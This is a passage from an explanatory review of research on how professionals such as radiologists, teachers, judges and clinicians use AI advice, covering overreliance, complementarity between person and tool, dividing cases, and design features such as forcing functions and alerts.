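| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped radiologists resist wrong advice, although even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images with wrong advice right. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the experiment had only 27 participants in three groups. The benefit of experience also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 30% of its suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, the very experienced radiologists get about 71% of all images right and the inexperienced ones 62%. If only 5% were wrong, and each group's accuracy with right and wrong advice stayed the same, the figures would be about 80% and 77%.

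A larger study, *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024), tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. But years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from the AI's help. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's errors had a large effect and tended to make the radiologists' own readings worse.

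The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Dratsch and colleagues tested how well people resist bad advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the total gain or loss from having advice, good and bad. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may ignore a wrong suggestion that would have misled a beginner, but also ignore a right one that would have corrected her own mistake. A hospital therefore can't decide who should have the tool by seniority, or even by how well people read X-rays without it. It would have to test the same radiologists with and without the advice.

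### Teachers and a mark labelled as AI

People may also judge advice by its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in one version of the work, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

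When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh one, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for other differences, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or about 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect of the same size.

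The label matters less than the advice itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark, so an average error of 1.38 means teachers closed, on average, only about half of that gap, even when the mark came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues designed the task to be easy, but teachers in a survey had little reason to put effort into it. Some may also have thought that counting correct answers is a poor way to mark.

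Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect did not differ significantly with years of teaching. The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology, and no clear effect on the others. Enthusiasts for technology may therefore not be the best at checking it. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and being good with technology is different from knowing the faults of a particular marking tool.

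The paper's explanation is less convincing. It attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it marked harshly, but they rated its ability below a colleague's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

### Whether people lose skill when a tool helps them

People who can correct a tool may later lose that ability. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From the end of 2021, the centres used software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but only in some examinations.

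The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

As with the COMPOSER sepsis alert, a before-and-after comparison leaves other explanations open. Doctors find fewer growths when they are in a hurry, and these doctors were busier in the second period. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in that period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first.

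Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing things out, and searched less carefully on the days without it. The remedy depends on the cause. Doctors who have lost a skill need to practise without the software, while those whose attention has lapsed may only need a reminder that it is off. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design could help distinguish the two causes, because some participants lose the tool. A lapse of attention should fade within days or weeks of losing it, while a loss of skill should last longer.

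The risk to workers' skills probably depends on which part of the work the tool takes over. The junior workers in Allegheny had never screened calls without a score, but they still took every call and could read the records themselves, so they practised the main part of the job every day. An endoscopist who waits for the software to highlight growths stops practising how to find them, the skill she would need if the software missed one.

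### Which kind of expertise to look for

On this evidence, an institution should look for people who know when their own judgement is better than the tool's. Years of experience are a poor guide to who can do this. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions about mammograms, but it did not predict which judges overrode well, which hotline workers compensated for wrong scores or which radiologists gained from AI. General familiarity with technology is an even worse guide. Skill at the task is necessary, because someone who is never right when the tool is wrong cannot improve on its predictions, but skill helps only if people rely on it in the right cases.

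The evidence for self-knowledge is partly indirect, because none of these studies asked people how sure they were and then checked whether their confident overrides were right more often than their doubtful ones. An institution could do this by having staff record their confidence with each override. It would need many overrides to judge any one person's accuracy. If an employee is right in 30 of 50 overrides, the 95% interval for her accuracy runs from about 46% to 74%, so she may be doing no better than chance. If she is right in 240 of 400, it runs from about 55% to 65%, and her overrides are almost certainly raising accuracy.

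For bail judges, such a record would cover only the cases where they released defendants against the tool's advice, because of the selective labels problem. A judge could have an excellent record on those cases and still detain dozens of harmless people the tool would have released. To check the detentions, the court would have to compare judges who see similar defendants, as Angelova and colleagues did, but even their data were too noisy to assess individual judges reliably.

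## Comparing the person, the tool and the two together

When people say that a person and a tool work better together, they may mean that the person does better with the tool than without it. Or they may mean complementarity, where the two together do better than either would alone. The first claim can be true when the second is false. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used difficult kidney cases, unaided clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for clinicians helped by a language model and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

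With a strong tool, a person can easily do better than they would alone. A clinician who copied out GPT-5's answers would have gone from 37% to 77% while contributing nothing. Comparing the person with and without the tool is still the relevant test if the law requires a person to decide, because the tool alone is then not an option. An institution that could let the tool decide, or that pays for human review because it expects the reviewer to add something, needs evidence that the two together do better than either alone. That requires measuring the person alone, the tool alone and the two together, and many studies leave out the tool alone.

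### The arithmetic of complementarity

Suppose that a person is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a tool in 85%. What they could achieve together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Here are two possibilities for 1,000 cases:

| | Errors are independent | The tool errs only where the person does too |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 800 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 0 |
| Only the tool right | 170 | 50 |
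| Both wrong | 30 | 150 |
| At least one right | 970 (97%) | 850 (85%) |

If the person is wrong on every case the tool gets wrong, she can do no better than accept all of its answers. Because a blurred X-ray or a thin case file is hard for both, most real pairs probably share some of their mistakes, but not all.

To reach 97%, she would have to choose correctly in all 290 cases where she and the tool disagree. If she always defers to the tool, the pair gets 850 right, and if she tosses a coin for each disagreement, 825. To beat the tool, she has to choose correctly in more than 170 of the 290 disagreements, or 59%. If she manages 70%, the pair gets 883 right, a gain of only about 3 points over the tool alone out of a possible 12. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives formal limits from the same two factors: how correlated the errors are and how well people can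 tell whom to trust.

The ceiling is less strict when there are more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair may then choose an answer that neither proposed at first. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the tool suggests fluid, the disagreement may send her back to the image, where she notices a tumour. (A second look can also talk her out of a correct answer.)

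### What experiments find on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the person, the tool and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and included 370 comparisons. Few involved generative AI, and about 85% of the comparisons concerned choices between fixed options, so the results are a better guide to scores and classifiers than to today's language models.

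The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. A positive figure means that the pair did better:

| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
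| The same, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

An effect of 0.64 would put the average aided person at about the 74th percentile of unaided people. The tools helped people, but a person and a tool together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creating content rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant.

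The largest contrast is between the last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing, and reached 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right for about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Compared with the better of the two alone, the pairs achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible gain with the birds and none with the reviews.

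Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the tool. That may be right, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The person had the final say in more than 95% of these systems. Someone who changes her mind only some of the time will perform closer to her own unaided level than to the tool's. If she is better than the tool, she will do only slightly worse than she would have alone, but if the tool is better, she will do much worse than it would have.

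The results varied so much that the average loss is a poor guide to any particular tool. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while an institution has to choose in advance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the loss was no longer detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, but the newest figures don't support the idea that pairs were improving. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so most recent research on generative AI can't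 show whether the person added anything.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check. A second AI model, from a different company, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures in another sample of 30. Removing the outliers reduced the loss to 0.20, so the direction of the result does not seem to depend on a few odd experiments. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it adds no evidence about tools like the PSA.

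Some pairs do perform better than either the person or the tool alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of person and model, a gain of about 10%. Both the people and the model also had the recommendation of a conventional stock-control formula. The gain is very unlikely to be due to which participants took part, but the experiment used only three sets of demand figures, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to others.

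### How radiologists combined their evidence with the AI's

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) gives the most detailed explanation of why people with access to a better prediction so often fail to match it. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed old chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The AI's estimate was based only on the image. The radiologists' assessments were compared with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

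The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own judgements reached 0.88, so those judgements contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Having the clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. Seeing the AI's probability moved their estimates towards it but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worsened when it gave an intermediate one.

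Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the correct way to combine the two. It is simplest in odds, where a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

odds with the AI = (odds on her own evidence)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule sets b and d to 1. She also measures that strength among patients whose X-rays and histories look the same to her. She and the AI are looking at the same image, so she could otherwise count the same evidence twice.

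For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts this patient's probability at 20%. On its own, that is a mild warning, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 (from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4). But the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow and put the probability at 40%. The AI usually gives a much higher figure when a patient with such a shadow has the condition, so suppose that a 20% is half as common among those patients as among patients with the shadow who don't have it. The AI's prediction is then reassuring and should halve the radiologist's odds, from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 3, which lowers her probability to 25%.

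The radiologists in the experiment did not reason like this. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. With those values, the radiologist in the example would raise their estimate from 40% to about 46%.

Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only waste some of its help. Ignoring the overlap is worse because it can move people in the wrong direction, as in the example. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this could happen in 22.5% of assessments, where the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate on average. In another 25.1%, it made them clearly more accurate. In the remaining 52.4%, radiologists moved in the right direction but could go too far, and they did slightly worse on average. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

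Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, and other models of the radiologists' reasoning might fit the data as well. The finding that uncertain predictions did harm is more secure because it comes directly from the randomised comparison. That finding is enough to show that the radiologists were not using the predictions correctly, since extra information never makes decisions worse on average when it is used correctly.

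Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI, but their study reanalyzes this experiment and so does not independently support it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 reanalysis by Martin, in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. That is more direct evidence for the value of self-knowledge than the studies of overrides provide.

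The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output but had no chance to learn from their mistakes with it. Doctors who use a tool for years may respond differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because few of the more than 100,000 scans would have involved a death that a better reading could prevent.

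### Doctors with language models

Language models can also read the clinical history, and they can explain their suggestions. In the best-known trial of doctors using one, from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had conventional reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a difference of 2 percentage points between the two groups' diagnostic reasoning scores (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, though this comparison was exploratory.

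GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later trials with stronger models show a similar order. The kidney trial and a trial by Everett and colleagues, which the kidney paper summarises, both included the model alone:

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without it |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
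| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows use different measures, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. In the two later trials, doctors with the model closed about half of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone, or somewhat more, while Goh's physicians closed hardly any of it. The trials also differed in design, so these results don't show that doctors have learned to use the models. The clinicians in the kidney trial had no other reference sources, which left more room for the model to help, and they were given fixed suggestions instead of a chat window.

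Even a capable model doesn't always help doctors. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, plain advice raised accuracy by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Models may have more room to help with treatment decisions than with diagnosis. In another trial described in *Calibrated Reliance*, GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on such decisions by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), though they took about two minutes longer on each case.

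There are few good comparisons. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians with and without a model, and only ten met their criteria. Two of these measured diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate is that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, includes both a large loss of accuracy and a large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always do better than the model.

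Nearly all this evidence comes from written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a large trial with real patients, run in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but aren't doctors, to work with or without a language model in the medical record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the interval includes no effect and the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, the trial is poor evidence of a benefit, though it found no sign of harm. No patients were treated by the model alone, so the trial can't test complementarity.

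### Should strong tools decide routine cases alone?

Some people conclude from results like these that a tool should decide routine cases by itself once it is better than the staff. The main premise, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that where answers can be checked and AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. Human review also costs money. The models' lead extends beyond invented cases. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that Brodeur and colleagues found a reasoning model outperformed physicians on tests that included real emergency patients.

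*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that researchers should judge the clinician and the model as a team, and that testing one against the other reveals little about the clinical value of using both. Several good objections to automation support this view.

Test cases leave out most private information. Whoever wrote a case for a trial had already questioned the patient, examined her and decided which findings mattered. A doctor in a clinic does all that herself, and may notice that the patient hesitates when asked about alcohol. Trials that use written cases therefore test doctors on the part of the job where they have the least advantage over the tool. But some private information can later be given to a tool. The AI in Agarwal's study lacked the clinical history that helped the radiologists, and a hospital could give that history to a newer AI.

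Test cases also usually have a right answer, while many real decisions depend on values. There is a right answer about whether a lung has a clot, but whether a frail patient of 90 should have surgery depends partly on what she wants. In Dane County, whether the judge did better than the PSA alone depends on how bad one thinks a needless cash bond is. An institution can settle some of these questions in advance by choosing a cut-off, if the cases are similar enough for one cut-off to suit them all.

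Responsibility is a weaker objection, because a hospital can answer for a tool's decisions without having a doctor sign each one.

Average accuracy can also hide rare but disastrous errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the tool alone makes 48 minor errors and 2 disastrous ones, while the pair makes 60 minor errors and 1 disastrous one. The tool has the lower error rate, 5.0% against 6.1%, but the pair is better if a disastrous error is more than 12 times as bad as a minor one.

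These objections are strong against automating a whole job and much weaker against automating a narrow class of cases within it. Reading normal-looking chest X-rays is a good candidate for automation because most of the relevant information is in the image, experts can check the answer, and nobody disputes what counts as a mistake. Bail and child protection are poor candidates because much of the relevant information isn't in any database, the outcomes are partly hidden, and people disagree about what counts as a good decision. The simulation by Grimon and Mills also suggests that the tools now in use would not clearly do better alone.

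### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases a hospital should give to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The best split depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis, since a radiologist costs about $10 a case and the AI almost nothing. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This would save about $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, and would also improve the decisions. If radiologists could combine the evidence correctly, they should instead work with the AI on many more cases.

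Dividing cases is attractive because nobody has to judge whom to trust each time. Take the person who is right in 80% of cases and the tool that is right in 85%, and suppose that their accuracy varies with the tool's confidence:

| | Cases | Tool right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is confident | 600 | 582 (97%) | 498 (83%) |
| Tool is unsure | 400 | 268 (67%) | 302 (75.5%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 850 | 800 |

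If the tool decides the 600 cases and the person decides the other 400, they get 884 right. That is slightly more than if she reviewed all 1,000 with the tool's advice and chose correctly in 70% of disagreements, and she does less than half the work. Dividing the cases this way achieves complementarity even though the person and the tool don't collaborate on individual cases.

This arrangement depends on the tool being reliable when its confidence is high, which an institution has to check on its own cases. A tool that is right in 85% of cases overall may be no more accurate when its confidence is high than when it is low, and then dividing the work this way gains nothing. The division may also change how people judge cases. A radiologist who sees only difficult X-rays may come to expect disease in all of them, and she gets no practice at recognising a healthy lung. Agarwal and colleagues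 did not test this, because their radiologists saw an ordinary mixture of cases.

The institution should also keep sending human reviewers a random share of the cases that the tool would decide. In the example, the tool would decide 6,000 of 10,000 cases a year, so a 5% sample would be 300. If the tool was right in 291 of them, its accuracy on the 6,000 is probably between 94% and 98%, and a fall to 90% the following year would be easy to notice. Reviewers should assess these cases without seeing the tool's answer, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

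## Arranging the work so that advice helps

The evidence is mixed on whether everyone who uses a tool should have to assess a case before seeing the tool's answer, as it is for most choices about how to present advice. The requirement seems sensible because a reviewer who assesses the case first cannot simply agree with the tool.

### Judging the case first

Having to judge first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations of its advice did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed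 better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that the researchers made steadily worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

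One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, and this did not improve its performance. In the final block, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no margin of error, and with 48 physicians in all, the gap could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that an early judgement is not a reliable safeguard. Writing down a view protects a good judgement from bad advice, but it can also make someone cling to a bad one. The physicians' first views may have been poor in the final block, because the researchers deliberately mismatched what they heard and saw.

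In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own with doctors who gave theirs first. The order made little difference to overall scores, which were 3 points higher for doctors who saw the analysis first (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence against making people judge first when the tool is strong, although the trial used written cases and the model was usually right.

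When doctors in the trial went first, they entered their answers into the system before the model gave its analysis, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A second opinion from a language model is more useful if the software produces it before the model receives the user's view.

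An institution that wants early judgements only to measure the tool's influence can ask for them in a random sample of cases.

### A score or a recommendation

A recommendation includes someone else's decision about how much risk is acceptable, which a score leaves to staff. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues) reproduces the table that New Jersey used to turn PSA scores into recommendations. The recommendations range from release without conditions, through increasingly strict monitoring, to "no release" for the highest scores. Under the instructions, the recommendation for a murder charge is no release, whatever the scores.

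In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to a rating that judges could already hear made them more lenient, perhaps partly because the recommendation protected them from blame. This is the best evidence that the form of advice matters. A recommendation therefore suits an institution with a policy it is willing to defend and wants staff to apply. Where staff often know things that no policy could anticipate, a score alone leaves them more room to use that knowledge. Randomly showing some staff the score and others the recommendation would test the effect of form better than Kentucky's reform, which changed several things at once.

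### Advice in every case or only in some

Most tools give the advice that would be best if people always followed it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) starts instead from what people will do with the advice. In its main example, a company's tool can recommend that a manager hire an applicant, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. The company should choose whichever leads to the best final decision.

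They assume that a recommendation never pushes a manager in the opposite direction, so she either follows it or does what she would have done anyway. Advice then changes the result only where she would follow it and would otherwise have decided differently. If her willingness to follow doesn't depend on who is right in the particular case, the gain for each kind of applicant is:

gain = cases × share of advice she follows × (tool's accuracy − her accuracy)

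Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

| Kind of applicant | Cases | Manager right without advice | Tool right | Advice she follows | Change in right decisions if the tool advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager is sure and usually right | 400 | 90% | 70% | 20% | −16 |
| Manager is sure but often wrong | 200 | 60% | 80% | 10% | +4 |
| Manager is unsure | 400 | 60% | 80% | 70% | +56 |

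The manager gets 720 decisions right without advice, and the tool alone would get 760. With advice on every applicant, she gets 764. If the tool makes no recommendation for the first group, she gets 780. Nearly all the gain comes from the third group, where she is likely to be wrong and likely to follow the tool's advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment. Each participant was randomly assigned one design of recommendations and made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it made better decisions than unaided participants or any of the algorithms alone.

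A real employer would need records of how managers decide without advice and when they follow it. Managers may also change their behaviour once they understand the design, for example by treating a missing recommendation as approval. Some people may react against advice, which the model assumes they never do.

Selective advice may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people making eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups then got advice on the last two decisions.

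Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, 53% of those who had experienced the gaps accepted this later advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Among everyone else, 68% of those who had experienced the gaps accepted it and 73% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting the advice did no harm here because all of it was sound, but accepting advice from a worse tool might.

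When the selective group got no advice, the other group was advised to switch to a second good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. This weakens the comparison, because the self-described experts may have disliked these needless corrections more than they valued getting no advice. Even so, that would be a practical reason to leave out advice that adds nothing.

### Explanations

Yacoby and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as having one fewer prior conviction. The participants were eight sitting judges in two American states, all from districts that used the PSA. They thought aloud while deciding whether to release hypothetical defendants, then saw the explanations.

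The explanations did not change the judges' decisions. The judges first thought the explanations described real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the explanations and said they had to decide about the actual defendant. Coaching on how to use the explanations made no difference. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was responsible. A judge may ask whether the victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had a different past.

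Eight judges completing about four cases each are too few to show how common this reaction is, though they were strikingly consistent. Their reaction was also reasonable, because a milder recommendation for a man with one fewer conviction is no reason to treat this man as if he had one fewer. But they overlooked that the explanation shows how close he is to a cut-off. A printout could instead state that he is one point over the limit, which might be easier to use.

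Explanations may be more useful when they help people check the advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants where explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. A judge reading a bail printout could spot a scoring error in seconds from the date of a missed hearing and a link to the warrant, but not from a list of the formula's weights.

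### Reasons and teams

An institution can make agreeing no easier than overriding by asking staff for the same short reason in both cases, such as which fact in the file mattered most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* includes giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the forcing functions that reduce overreliance. It also cites an experiment in which people relied less on AI suggestions when they had to consider why each might be wrong, but the most effective designs were often the most frustrating.

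Requiring a reason that takes 30 seconds to write would add about eight hours of work per 1,000 hearings. The reasons may also turn into stock phrases, like "flight risk", which was accepted as a reason in Kentucky. A supervisor can check for this by counting how often the same words recur. If half of one judge's reasons are identical, the requirement probably isn't making her think.

A team may notice things one person would miss, or its members may follow whoever speaks first. The child protection studies cannot show which is more common, because teams made the decisions both with and without the score. Asking members to write down their views before anyone reads out the score would at least reveal disagreements that the discussion might hide.

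### Timing and feedback in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, changed many of these features in one tool. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to get a language model's comments on a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

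The second version runs in the background and checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional comments. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool also gave red alerts too readily at first, flagging missing details of medical history that clinicians could not realistically record for everyone. Penda raised the threshold so that clinicians would not ignore the alerts.

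Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

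#### What active rollout changed

In the first month, the tool made little difference. About 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians with the tool and among the others, for whom Penda ran it without showing them the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, had experienced users coach their colleagues, discussed real cases where an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their rates compared with those of their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

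The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active rollout. But by a rough calculation, the difference between the two figures has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Clinicians also had more practice by then and the software was faster, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The fall in unresolved alerts is better evidence that clinicians changed how they worked.

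Clinicians who saw the alerts also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of their visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share hardly changed among the other clinicians.

Penda's comparisons of clinicians with their peers were riskier feedback than the alerts, because they rewarded clinicians for complying with the tool. With a poor tool, the same method would encourage people to accept its mistakes. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally of high quality, which makes its approach more defensible.

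OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which is a good safeguard against bias, but they saw only what clinicians had written. Some of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, which was the largest fall.

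#### Whether patients did better

In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The later randomised trial at Penda, described in the previous section, also found no clear difference in treatment failures.

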